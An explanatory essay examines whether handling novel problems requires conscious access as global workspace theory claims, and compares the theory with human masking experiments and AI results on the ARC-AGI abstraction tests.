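# Does handling novel problems require conscious processing? The global workspace claim and AI results on abstraction tests

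## Global broadcast, and what makes a problem novel

Global workspace theory is an account of what consciousness is and what it is for. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out as a theory of the mind in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), and since 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have developed a version that names particular networks in the brain. In both versions, many specialised processes do most of the brain's work unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it becomes available to many of them at once. Baars and Dehaene hold that this wide availability matters most when a task is new and routine processing does not suffice.

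If they are right, a system without such a mechanism should do badly on problems unlike those it has met before. For some years AI seemed to fit that prediction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, could write fluent prose but failed at small visual puzzles that take most people about half a minute. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a series of tests whose designers try to make every problem new to the test-taker. When ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the series, released the third test in March, people could solve every game in it and the best AI models scored 0.26%. By September a new model from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

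When earlier models failed, their failure could be taken as indirect support for the theory. Now that newer systems do better, that interpretation needs defending. The newer systems may contain something that functions as a workspace, or problems of this sort may never have required one and the earlier models may have failed for more ordinary reasons.

### From a familiar route to a closed road

Someone driving home along a familiar route keeps to the lane, judges the gap to the car in front and slows for the usual bend with little thought, while their mind is on dinner. *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on "Autopilot"*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people drove the same simulated route repeatedly. By the fifth and sixth sessions, they spoke of "zoning out" or "going on autopilot".

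Suppose a barrier stands across the road, and the driver's routine has no next step. On the workspace account, visual information about the barrier competes with everything else that might occupy the driver, including the radio and dinner. When the barrier information wins, which is called selection, it becomes available to all the connected processes, which is called broadcast. The driver can then remember side streets, plan a detour, explain the delay to a passenger and reach for the indicator. The processes behind these actions don't each need a direct connection to the part of the visual system that detects barriers.

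Baars compares the workspace to a newspaper that carries one story to a wide public of specialists who otherwise work independently. Just as a newspaper does not print contradictory versions of a story on the same day, the workspace holds only one consistent message at a time. Dehaene says in his 2025–26 lecture course, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, that a person can likewise consciously process only one mental object at a time, and that a second has to wait. This is why the driver working out a detour stops following what the passenger is saying. The limit is also a reason for practised work to be left to the specialists.

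In the simulator experiment, however, drivers had become less likely by the seventh session to notice when buildings disappeared or traffic signs changed. Information about a change is broadcast only if it is selected first, and a person following a well-practised routine can miss the change.

Dehaene's group also proposed a physical mechanism for broadcast. Neurons with long-range connections link the brain's specialised areas to one another. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex but are found in other regions too. When a stimulus is below a threshold strength, their activity rises a little and dies away, but above the threshold it jumps into a self-sustaining state. This jump is called ignition. In the resulting state, one subset of the neurons codes for the current content and inhibition silences the rest.

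Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, place the jump in brain activity roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. Their evidence comes from experiments that compare trials on which people report a stimulus with trials on which they do not. Many of these experiments use masking, showing a stimulus so briefly, and so close in time to others, that people do not report seeing it. Unseen stimuli still leave traces in the brain, sometimes for more than a second, but as a slowly decaying wave without the jump. Researchers still disagree about which recorded signals mark conscious access and which reflect what people do with the information afterwards.

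### Access and experience

"Consciousness" has at least two meanings here, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in 1995. In conscious access, information can be reported, reasoned with and used to guide action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it, whether or not it is used. The driver has conscious access to the barrier in that she can mention it, plan around it and brake for it. How its orange stripes look to her is part of her phenomenal consciousness.

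Researchers disagree about whether the two ever occur separately in people. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, revisit a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. He briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When asked for all the letters, they could report about four. But when a tone played after the letters had disappeared, and its pitch indicated one row, they could report the letters in that row. Block takes this as a sign that people experience more than they can report. Others reply that the tone may alter what people consciously see, since later events can still influence perception.

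The claim about novelty concerns conscious access. Mashour and colleagues use "consciousness" to mean conscious access unless they specify otherwise, and *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) ties novel and spontaneous behaviour to access in particular. Dehaene goes further and holds that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. Critics find this part the least convincing. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) objects that the theory tends to conflate experience with access. Sergent and de Vignemont think the theory can explain why information is accessible, but find it unclear how it accounts for the feel of an experience.

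The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness may be nothing more than making information available across a system. Phenomenal consciousness might be just one way of getting integrated information to where it is needed, the one that human evolution happened to produce, and other systems might do the same job without it. Solving a new puzzle is therefore evidence of access consciousness at most. A machine could in principle broadcast information among its parts without having any subjective experience, and no test score will settle whether it has any.

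### Five kinds of novelty

Experimenters who study people and engineers who test AI both talk about "new" tasks, often meaning quite different things.

The least demanding case is an unfamiliar stimulus, such as a sound or shape that a person has not encountered before, or not recently. Merely detecting one does not seem to require consciousness. Mashour and colleagues report that the auditory cortex can produce an error signal when a rare sound interrupts a run of identical ones, even during sleep or coma. A later signal, which occurs when sounds break a pattern spanning a whole sequence, appears only under conscious conditions.

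A new combination of known operations need not contain anything strange. In the driver's detour, she has made each of the turns before, and only their order is new. Similarly, someone who knows how to double a number and how to subtract three might be asked to do one and then the other for the first time.

Sometimes nobody states the operations, and the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples. The first two ARC tests consist of such problems. Each problem shows several pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and then a last "before" for which the test-taker must produce the "after". In the puzzle that Hackett describes in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, the rule is to copy the pink squares and add a yellow one wherever it would turn an L-shape into a two-by-two block. Hardly anyone has practised that rule, but everyone who attempts the puzzle knows that the task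 is to produce the missing grid.

A problem is more novel still when even its goal is unknown. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of selecting a cell, and gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The player must therefore try things, watch what changes and guess which state of the board to aim for.

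The last kind of novelty is an idea nobody has had. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, most of which a person can finish in a few minutes. So success at this kind of novelty does not guarantee success at the others. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the software that connected the model to the games, which is a reason to be careful about treating any such score as a measure of the model alone.

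### New to whom?

Whether a problem is novel depends on what a person or machine has already learned. A closed road can puzzle a commuter even though it is routine for a taxi driver who meets three a week. Baars goes further, arguing that we can recognise something as new only against a familiar background. The closure surprises the commuter because she knows about roads, barriers and side streets. He argues that she could not experience an event that violated every expectation she had.

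For an AI model, the background is its training data, the examples from which it learned. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, gives an example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The trick question with one kilo of each is common on the internet, and the model gave the answer to that question instead. The altered question is easier for a person than the original, but to the model it was a new problem that looked like an old one. Chollet concludes that success depends on familiarity and has nothing to do with complexity, but the results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend without qualification.

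Researchers call a problem out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the examples in a system's training data. That difference is hard to measure. To check whether two games were too alike, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If one existed, the games probably shared too much. This is a sensible way to check whether the games differ from one another, but it cannot show how far they differ from a given model's training data, which outsiders seldom know in full.

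How much a good score shows also depends on the system's prior experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition of intelligence as, roughly, the speed at which a system acquires a skill divided by the experience, prior knowledge and built-in structure it needed. By that measure, solving a puzzle after practising on a million similar ones shows much less intelligence than solving it without that practice.

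### What the AI systems consist of

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the program to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward. A plain language model starts its answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model has been further trained to write out intermediate steps first, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

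Search means generating many candidate solutions or plans and keeping those that pass a check. A common form in ARC competitions is the "refinement loop" (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*), in which a system repeatedly revises its program for a single task.

A language model relies on software, called a harness, to pass it observations, store its notes and carry out its actions. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model selects carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning state between moves and compresses long histories so that earlier work stays usable. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

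There are three main explanations of why earlier models failed. The missing-broadcast explanation is that they lacked a global workspace. This is in the spirit of Dehaene's remark that in current machines one program may hold information that the others ignore. The data explanation is that training had not covered the concepts or formats the problems needed. *ARC-AGI-3* leans towards this explanation when it ties the reasoning of AI models to their knowledge of a domain. The search-and-memory explanation is that the models explored too few candidates or lost what they had learned. For example, according to OpenAI, a harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move.

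Missing broadcast and lost memory are harder to tell apart than they look. Notes that every later step of reasoning can consult make information widely available, which is much of what Baars requires of a workspace. A workspace that lost its contents after each move would be little help in learning a game.

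## What Baars and Dehaene say consciousness does for novel tasks

Baars and Dehaene both link consciousness to new tasks, but they make stronger claims in some texts than in others. In the weakest version, a new task activates the workspace. In a stronger version, broadcast also helps people handle the task, and in the strongest, they could not handle it without broadcast. Only the strongest version implies that an AI model without a workspace must fail on novel problems.

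### More novelty, more conscious time

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars groups the functions of consciousness under nine headings, including adaptation and learning. Under that heading, he claims that the more novel the material is, the longer people usually have to think about it consciously before they can deal with it. He doesn't claim that they would learn nothing without conscious thought, and he notes that psychologists had been arguing about that for years.

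Earlier in the book, Baars draws the claim as a hypothetical curve in which the more people have to learn, the more conscious exposure they need to learn it. He leaves the curve's starting point undefined. Defining it would mean deciding whether people can learn anything without conscious exposure.

He expects the curve to rise because a new task may need any process to exchange information with any other, which requires broadcast. In a practised task, the same few processes exchange information every time, so direct connections between them are enough.

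In *Cognitive views of consciousness*, Baars and McGovern (1996) compare the workspace to the podium at a scientific meeting. Experts who normally work at separate tables hear about a problem from the podium and form a new group to solve it. Once the group has a method, it can carry on without the podium. Baars says that, in the same way, a learner driver is very conscious of the steering wheel and pedals at first but hardly notices them after practice.

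### A simulated network meets a new task

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) turned the idea into a computer simulation in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They start by noting that people see and move without trying, though both take an enormous amount of computation, while working out 37 − 9 takes concentration. Mental effort therefore can't depend simply on how much computation a task needs.

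They divide the brain into two computational spaces. One is a set of specialised processors with mostly local connections, each handling something like colour, word recognition or movement. The other is the workspace, whose long-range neurons connect perceptual, motor, memory, evaluation and attention processors.

They tested this design on the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green ink, and has to name the ink colour. Most people read far more often than they name colours, so the word interferes with naming the ink colour. The simulated network had four units for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken names. Each word unit and each colour unit connected directly to the matching name unit, and the connections from the word units were stronger. Workspace units connected to all of these in random patches.

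Workspace activity affects a processor by multiplying its ordinary input. The activity S of an excitatory unit is

S = sigmoid(A × F(D))

where A is the sum of its ordinary inputs, D is the sum of the signals coming down from the workspace, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With no signal from above, F is 1 and the processor works as usual. A strong positive signal pushes F towards 2 and amplifies the input, whereas a strong negative one pushes it towards 0 and suppresses it.

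Two further signals, vigilance and reward, control the workspace itself. Vigilance makes workspace units more active. It loses a tenth of its value after each correct answer and rises half of the way to its maximum of 1 after each error. A single error raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, and it takes about ten correct answers in a row to bring it back down. The reward signal is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An error temporarily halves the strength of the connections between workspace units that were active together, which tends to break up the current pattern and let another one form. Reward also drives a slower rule that changes the lasting connections between processors, gradually strengthening those that lead to correct answers.

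The researchers ran 200 trials and switched to the Stroop task without warning after trial 20. Until then the direct connections had been enough, and the workspace had become inactive. After the switch, the network kept giving the word instead of the ink colour, and these errors raised vigilance. Patterns of activity suddenly appeared in the workspace and kept changing, partly at random, for about 30 trials as wrong answers eliminated one pattern after another. Then a pattern formed that amplified the colour processors and suppressed the word processors, and the answers became correct. In repeated simulations with different starting connections, such a pattern always formed after roughly 5 to 50 trials.

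For a while the network needed this pattern to perform correctly. Workspace activity stayed high even on the occasional trial where word and ink matched. Any lapse immediately caused an error, and each error triggered a new burst of activity. Meanwhile, the slow rule strengthened the direct connections from colours to names and weakened those from words. The network performed correctly without the workspace for longer and longer periods, until workspace activity stopped altogether.

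This gives the theory a definite mechanism, but the novelty it handles is rather modest. The network can already recognise colours and say their names, and only the choice between two known responses is new. The design gives it no way to create a colour processor if it starts without one. Success also depends on the patchy initial connections, which Dehaene and colleagues call crucial because they guarantee that some part of the workspace already has the links the task will need.

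Errors activate the workspace. The theory says that novel, unpredicted or emotionally relevant signals also increase its activity, but in the simulation vigilance depends only on whether answers are right. The researchers list a mechanism for detecting novelty as something still to be added. In the current model, a new task that happened to go well would not activate the workspace.

The workspace in this simulation searches as well as broadcasts. During those 30 or so trials, it generates candidate rules and discards the ones that fail, and the researchers call it a "generator of diversity". Dehaene and Changeux (2005) recall that their earlier models used spontaneous activity in the same way, to find the right rule in a card-sorting test and a multi-step solution to the Tower of London puzzle.

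Remembering something can also require the workspace, even in a routine task. Loops between the workspace and processors can keep activity going after a stimulus has disappeared. Plain colour naming, for example, normally needs no workspace, but it does if the network has to respond after a delay.

### Recruited, helpful or required

In a February 2026 lecture, Dehaene still traced his model to the 1998 simulation and to a 2001 paper he wrote with the neurologist Lionel Naccache. The claims in the two papers differ in strength.

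The simulation mainly supports the claim that novelty recruits the workspace. This version of the claim is the easiest to check because it predicts when workspace activity should rise and fall. But recruitment alone doesn't show that the activity is useful, just as a warning light comes on when an engine is in trouble but doesn't help repair it.

Baars's point about learning time implies that broadcast helps with new tasks. This would still hold if people turned out to manage some new tasks unconsciously, as long as they managed fewer of them or took longer. The simulation also supports this claim, since the workspace produces correct answers long before the direct connections have changed enough to do so. It doesn't show that the workspace is necessary, because the trained network performs the task without it. That leaves open whether a network with only direct connections could eventually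 have learned the task, with many more errors along the way.

*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) states in its abstract that consciousness "is required" for some tasks, including "novel combinations of operations", holding information over time and starting intentional behaviour spontaneously. The paper is more cautious in the section that argues for this, which it introduces as "clearly more speculative" than the earlier sections. There it says only that these tasks "seem to require" consciousness.

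Dehaene and Naccache's evidence on novel combinations comes from experiments by the psychologist Philip Merikle and his colleagues, in which people could reverse a habitual response only when they could see the cue. They tentatively generalise from this to planning a new strategy, evaluating it, controlling its execution and correcting its errors, none of which they think can happen unconsciously. But the evidence covers only one kind of laboratory conflict. Someone could accept that an unseen word cannot help a person reverse a habit and still doubt that every sort of planning needs consciousness.

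Dehaene and Naccache also allow that a new and complex sequence of operations can run unconsciously once a conscious instruction has set it up. For example, people told to press the right-hand key for numbers above five begin to prepare that response even when such a number is masked. But the theory predicts that a masked stimulus cannot determine which sequence to use from one trial to the next. Nobody had tested this prediction directly when Dehaene and Naccache wrote.

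Baars, too, moved towards the strong version. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) asks readers to notice how the meaning of "set" changes after "tennis", "jet" or "sun". Baars writes that nobody had ever shown people combining two pieces of information in this way when the input was unconscious, so consciousness seems to be required. Because this argument rests on a lack of counterexamples, its strength depends on how well researchers have looked for them.

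Baars had already proposed a test in his 1988 book. He predicted that a masked "hot dog" should make people quicker to recognise "sausage" as a word, because they know the phrase, but that a masked "cold dog" should not help them recognise "husky". Working out an unfamiliar phrase takes several processes that don't normally work together. He knew of one report that supported the prediction.

In the same chapter, however, Baars suggests that a masked stimulus might enter the workspace too briefly for the processes responsible for speech and memory to register it. People could then do a limited amount of novel processing on something they don't report seeing. If a masked "cold dog" did speed up responses to "husky", a defender of the theory could therefore say that broadcast had occurred. To keep the claim testable, its defenders would need to specify, before the experiment, some sign of broadcast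 other than the person's report.

### Which connections already exist

Dehaene and Naccache say more exactly when a task needs the workspace. They propose that a process with several operations can run unconsciously only if specialised processors, or modules, already exist for all of them and are suitably connected. The connections may come from evolution, development or practice. For example, a masked picture of a frightened face can affect a person's emotions because the brain has dedicated circuits linking the detection of such faces to the emotional response.

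This also explains why working out 37 − 9 takes more mental effort than reading a word, even though reading is complex. A practised reader already has the connections for reading the word, but most people have none ready-made for the subtraction. Whether a task needs the workspace therefore depends on what the person has already learned, just as novelty did for the commuter and the taxi driver.

The condition makes the strong claim more precise but also risks making it circular. Suppose people perform a new combination of operations without awareness. A defender can reply that the connection must have existed already, so the task wasn't novel for them. That reply is fair only if there is independent evidence of the connection, such as a record of what the people had practised or a known pathway between the brain areas involved. Without such evidence, "novel" comes to mean "needs consciousness",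 and no result could count against the theory.

In AI models, training takes the place of evolution, development and practice. If Dehaene and Naccache's condition carries over to them, a model without a workspace can still do anything for which training has built the right connections, but it fails where training has left a gap. The data explanation predicts nearly the same thing. Both explanations can be true of the same failure, because a model can have a gap in its training and also lack a workspace that would give it a general way to make up for that gap.

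A rise in scores after more training therefore doesn't refute the missing-broadcast explanation, because the new examples may have built the missing connection, just as practice did in the simulation. A failure on a new problem doesn't confirm the explanation either. Broadcast can combine existing abilities but can't supply a missing one, so a model with an excellent workspace would still fail if none of its parts could perform an operation the problem needs.

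The two explanations make different predictions when a system can already perform each operation a puzzle requires. A model might reliably rotate a shape and reliably recolour one, but fail when a puzzle asks for a rotation followed by a recolouring. Missing knowledge of either operation can't explain that failure. If training on that pair fixes only that pair, and the model then fails at rotating and copying, it seems to need a separate connection for every combination, as a system without broadcast should. A defender of the data explanation can still say that the model never learned the general skill of combining operations, and would expect varied practice at combining them to carry over to pairs outside the training set.

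### A supervisor for non-routine action

The idea that new tasks require a special system doesn't depend on broadcast. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed two levels of control. At the first level, learned routines called schemas compete, and a mechanism called contention scheduling selects among them. At the second, a supervisory attentional system can bias this selection. They hold that the second system is required when an action is new, poorly learned, critical or dangerous, or when it involves planning.

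When the driver reaches the closed road, the usual landmarks keep triggering the routine for the usual route. The supervisory system weakens that routine and favours another, such as turning into a side street. This account predicts much the same behaviour as Baars and Dehaene do, but it says that handling the new task depends on control over habits. Whether that control needs wide broadcast is a separate question.

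Dehaene and Naccache treat the supervisory system as one of several earlier names for what they call the workspace, but they deny that anything has to supervise the workspace. In their account, patterns of activity arise spontaneously, and the ones that suit the current goals and rewards survive. Tim Shallice himself later moved closer to their view. Baars and McGovern report that he came to think that no single control system is the conscious part of the mind, that each can operate unconsciously, and that consciousness may arise when several work together on one activity. Baars and McGovern consider this idea very close to broadcast.

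The distinction still matters for AI. We can't tell from the wrong answer alone why ChatGPT made its mistake about the steel and the feathers. The number 10 may never have reached the part of the computation that produced the answer, which would be a failure of broadcast. It may have reached that part, but nothing held back the habitual reply. Or the training data may have made one answer overwhelmingly likely.

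### Doubts that consciousness does anything

All of this assumes that consciousness has a function. The biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it. In *Functions of Consciousness*, Seth (2008) distinguishes two doubts that are often raised together. According to epiphenomenalism, consciousness exists but has no effect on what the brain does. According to conscious inessentialism, any intelligent activity that people perform consciously could in principle take place without consciousness. The second doesn't imply the first, because consciousness could contribute to an activity in people even if the activity is possible without it, just as a lift can take someone upstairs even if she could have walked.

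Supporters of epiphenomenalism often cite an experiment by Benjamin Libet. He asked people to bend their hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they became aware of the urge. A brain signal began about 350 milliseconds before that moment. Seth replies that this would show at most that consciousness doesn't start that kind of movement. The participants had also consciously taken in the instructions beforehand, and would hardly have moved their hands without them. This fits Dehaene and Naccache's view that a conscious instruction can set up a process that then runs unconsciously.

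The philosopher David Rosenthal raises a different doubt in *Consciousness and its function* (2008). He accepts that being awake and aware of things is crucial to getting by, but finds it much less clear that being conscious makes a thought or desire more useful. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought about being in that state, and, as Seth explains, the original state has the same effects with or without that further thought. For example, someone who wants a drink will reach for the glass whether or not she notices that she wants it.

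Baars answers such doubts by pointing to what happens when consciousness is lost. Distraction, masking and anaesthesia all impair or abolish the functions on his list, and he says habituation and automatic performance do too. This counts against the claim that conscious and unconscious processing are equally capable, but it is weaker evidence that consciousness itself is responsible for these functions, because each of these conditions changes other things too. For instance, a mask cuts short the brain's response to a stimulus, and that alone might explain why people can do less with it.

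Seth concludes that there is abundant evidence that consciousness has some function, but he sees a particular problem for workspace theory. Researchers have built computer models with a working global workspace, and few people would call those programs conscious. If the programs do what the theory says consciousness is for, then the architecture is enough and experience seems unnecessary. He adds that even invertebrates combine information to behave flexibly, and that unconscious learning is well documented in people and obvious in machines.

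Most of these objections do not undermine the claim about novelty, because that claim is about conscious access. Unconscious learning is a more direct challenge, because it might make it possible to handle new tasks without conscious access. The strength of that challenge depends on how new the tasks are.

### What the three explanations predict

Neither Baars nor Dehaene made predictions about language models in these texts. For each explanation, the table lists what we would expect if it were the main cause of a model's failures, assuming only one thing changes at a time.

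| Evidence | Missing-broadcast explanation | Data explanation | Search-and-memory explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | The model can perform each operation alone but fails at new combinations. Information present in one part of the system has no effect on the others. | The model fails at single operations, or misreads the format. It does well when the same problem appears in familiar terms. | Good ideas appear but too rarely, or the model loses them. It repeats mistakes, and results get worse as tasks get longer. |
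| More training data | Scores rise on the combinations in the data and much less on other combinations of the same operations. | Scores rise wherever the data supply the missing concept or format, including on new problems that use it. | Scores change little, unless the data teach the model to explore or keep notes better. |
| More search | Scores rise if the search itself tries new combinations. More attempts from the same habitual routine add little. | Scores change little, because the candidates all lack the missing concept. | Scores rise steadily, provided that some check can recognise a good candidate. |
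| Retained memory | Scores rise if every later step can use what is stored. They change little if only one part of the system can. | Scores change little, unless the stored observations reveal the missing concept. | Scores rise sharply on long tasks and hardly at all on short ones. |
| An added workspace | Scores rise on new combinations and hardly change on routine problems. | Scores change little. | Scores change little, beyond any gain from extra storage or extra attempts. |

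## Experiments on people doing new tasks without awareness

To test the strong version of the claim, psychologists hide information from people and see whether they can still use it in a new way. Usually they flash a word, number or shape, known as a prime, for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with a mask. People then respond to a visible target. If the prime changes how quickly or accurately they respond, it has affected them even though they didn't see it. Another method, continuous flash suppression, can hide a stimulus for longer. Psychologists show the stimulus to one eye and bright, rapidly changing patterns to the other, and people notice only the patterns.

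Researchers check for awareness either by asking people what they saw or by making them guess and counting the correct guesses, and the two methods can give different results. *Les limites du traitement subliminal* (2009), a lecture by Dehaene, describes an experiment in which Cheesman and Merikle shortened the time between the prime and the mask until people estimated their own success rate at below 55%, where chance was 50%. They were right 64.8% of the time. Either they saw more than they thought, or information they hadn't seen was guiding their guesses.

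### Going against a habit

Dehaene and Naccache based their claim about new strategies on experiments from Philip Merikle's laboratory, which used a version of the Stroop task with only two colours. *Parallels between Perception without Attention and Perception without Awareness* (Merikle and Joordens, 1997) repeated the basic experiment with 32 students. Each trial began with the word RED or GREEN in grey letters for 33 milliseconds. A row of grey ampersands then turned red or green, and the student pressed a button to indicate the colour. On three-quarters of the trials, the word named the wrong colour, so the sensible strategy was to expect the other colour.

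For half of the students, the ampersands covered the word immediately, too soon for most people to be aware of it. These students were faster when the word and the colour matched, which is the ordinary Stroop result. For the others, a blank screen delayed the ampersands until 167 milliseconds after the word appeared, so they could see the word. They were faster when the word and the colour differed, apparently because they had learned to use a misleading word as a clue.

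Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995), in *Measuring the Relative Magnitude of Unconscious Influences*, connected this reversal to another test of resisting a habit. They flashed a word, then showed its first three letters and asked people to complete them to form any other word. People mostly avoided the flashed word when it was shown for 241 milliseconds, but tended to give it when it was shown for only 50. Performance on this test predicted when the Stroop effect would reverse.

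Debner and Jacoby had used a similar test in 1994, and Dehaene gives their figures. Without any prime, people happened to complete the letters with the critical word 34% of the time. After a 50-millisecond prime they gave it 51% of the time, even though they were trying to avoid it. After a 500-millisecond prime this fell to 15%. When the task was instead to use the word if possible, the figures were 61% and 95%. Debner and Jacoby separated conscious from unconscious influence with two equations:

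Using the word = C + U(1 − C)

Failing to avoid it = U(1 − C)

C is the probability that the person is aware of the word and can control the response, and U is the probability that the person gives the word when unaware of it. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a C of 10% for the short prime and 80% for the long one. U rises much less, from 58% to 76%. The longer exposure seems to have mainly increased control.

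These results fit the theory, but the Stroop experiment has a weakness. Different students took part in the two conditions, and those who never saw the words had little chance to notice that the words usually named the wrong colour. They may not have had the strategy, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether an unseen word can trigger a strategy someone already has. Dehaene himself told his 2009 audience that researchers no longer considered this kind of Stroop experiment conclusive, and he referred the audience to later work by Bodner and Masson and by Kinoshita and colleagues.

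### Adding two, then comparing with five

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The Cognitive Architecture for Chaining of Two Mental Operations*, tested a combination of familiar operations more directly. They masked a digit and made people guess the answer to a task, such as naming the digit, adding two to it or saying whether it was larger than five. According to the summary of Dehaene's 2009 course, *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, participants did far better than chance at these single operations, even when they judged the digit invisible. When they had to add two and then say whether the result was larger than five, their scores fell almost to chance.

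This is probably the best evidence for the strong claim, because the same people could perform the separate steps. The missing-broadcast explanation predicts the same pattern for AI models.

A score near chance could still conceal some unconscious chaining. In the experiments with visible digits, people began the comparison before they had finished the addition, and at first they compared the digit on the screen with 5. The digit 4 is smaller than 5, but 4 + 2 is larger. If the same thing happens with a masked 4, the digit favours the answer "smaller" while the sum favours "larger", and the two influences could cancel out.

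Chaining also slows people down when they can see everything. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people perform two quick tasks in succession. People took longer when the tasks formed a chain than when they were independent, beyond the usual delay from doing two tasks in a row. We'd expect this if passing on a result requires a slow system with limited capacity. But the extra delay also means that the chained task was harder than the others, and a harder task may simply need better information.

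### Unaware, or badly informed?

The main problem with masking is that it makes the signal weak and brief as well as removing awareness. People may fail because the input is too poor for the task, and they might fail just as badly if they were aware of it.

A simple calculation shows how far this could explain the chaining result. Suppose that each of two steps has two possible outcomes, and that a masked digit leads to the right one 60% of the time. The final answer is right if both steps are right or if two errors cancel out:

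0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

By the usual statistical standard, it takes about 100 trials to distinguish a score of 60% from guessing between two outcomes, and about 2,400 to distinguish 52%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real addition has more than two possible outcomes. Still, with too few trials, chaining could seem to disappear without awareness even if unconscious processes passed on every result they had.

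Horga and Maia (2012) develop this objection into a theory in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*. They propose that conscious and unconscious processes may use the same parts of the brain and perform largely the same computations, differing mostly in the quality of the information. On this view, a signal could support a new task because it is clear enough, and people would usually be aware of such a signal.

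A workspace theorist can accept some of this, because under the theory a weak signal fails to set off ignition and so people don't report it. To separate the two views, we need cases in which people are unaware of a strong signal. Dehaene calls such information preconscious, meaning that the stimulus is strong enough to see but people's attention is on something else. He reserves "subliminal" for stimuli too weak to be seen even with full attention.

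Merikle and Joordens ran a second Stroop experiment that comes close to this. Another 32 students saw each word for 300 milliseconds with no mask. Half of them also listened to digits, two every second, and counted how often three odd numbers came in a row. The students who only judged colours reversed the Stroop effect, as before, but those who were also counting did not, although the word was in plain view.

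So a poor signal can't fully explain why the students lost the strategy. But Merikle and Joordens didn't show that the counting students were unaware of the words. They may have been aware of each word but too busy counting to work out or apply a strategy. That would still suggest that new strategies depend on something with limited capacity, which could be a workspace or a supervisory system like Norman and Shallice's.

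*No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson, 2025) raises the same difficulty in a different form. In the experiment, 27 people had to remember the height at which a circle or diamond appeared on a screen. A visible cue showed them which shape to remember and which side to expect it on, but on about 20% of trials the shape appeared on the other side. On most trials, continuous flash suppression hid the shape. After three to five seconds, a line appeared, and people said whether it was at the same height as the shape.

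Pedale and colleagues scored the answers with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell a match from a mismatch.

| | Shape on the expected side | Shape on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the shape | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| People did not see the shape | 0.15 | −0.07 |

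People who hadn't seen the shape did slightly better than chance when it appeared where they expected it, and no better than chance when it didn't. Pedale and colleagues conclude that unseen information can't redirect attention flexibly. However, even when people saw the shape, a misleading cue lowered their sensitivity (d′) by 0.87. When they didn't see it, their d′ was only 0.15 above chance at the expected location. If a misleading cue lowered d′ by anything close to 0.87 for unseen shapes too, performance would fall to chance whether or not redirecting attention requires consciousness.

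Better experiments might keep the signal constant and vary only awareness. *Modulation subliminale de la prise de décision* (2009), another of Dehaene's lectures, describes work by Vorberg and colleagues that shows this is possible for simple responses. As they lengthened the interval between the prime and what followed it, the prime's effect on response times grew steadily. With some kinds of masking, people became worse at identifying the prime over the same range of intervals, so a prime can become less visible without having less influence. If people could chain operations on the visible prime but not on an equally influential invisible one, the weak-signal objection would be much less convincing.

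### Digits outside the practised set

Some experiments suggest that unconscious processing is more flexible than these failures imply. In 2001, Naccache and Dehaene asked people whether a visible target number, always 1, 4, 6 or 9, was larger or smaller than five. A masked prime appeared for 43 milliseconds before each target. People responded faster when the prime and the target were on the same side of five. Dehaene reports that the difference was 22 milliseconds for primes that also served as targets. For 2, 3, 7 and 8, which people had never responded to in the experiment, it was 10 milliseconds and still reliable.

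Participants had never pressed a button for 2, 3, 7 or 8, so practice at pressing a button for each digit can't explain this result. Naccache and Dehaene argued that people unconsciously worked out whether the new primes were larger than five.

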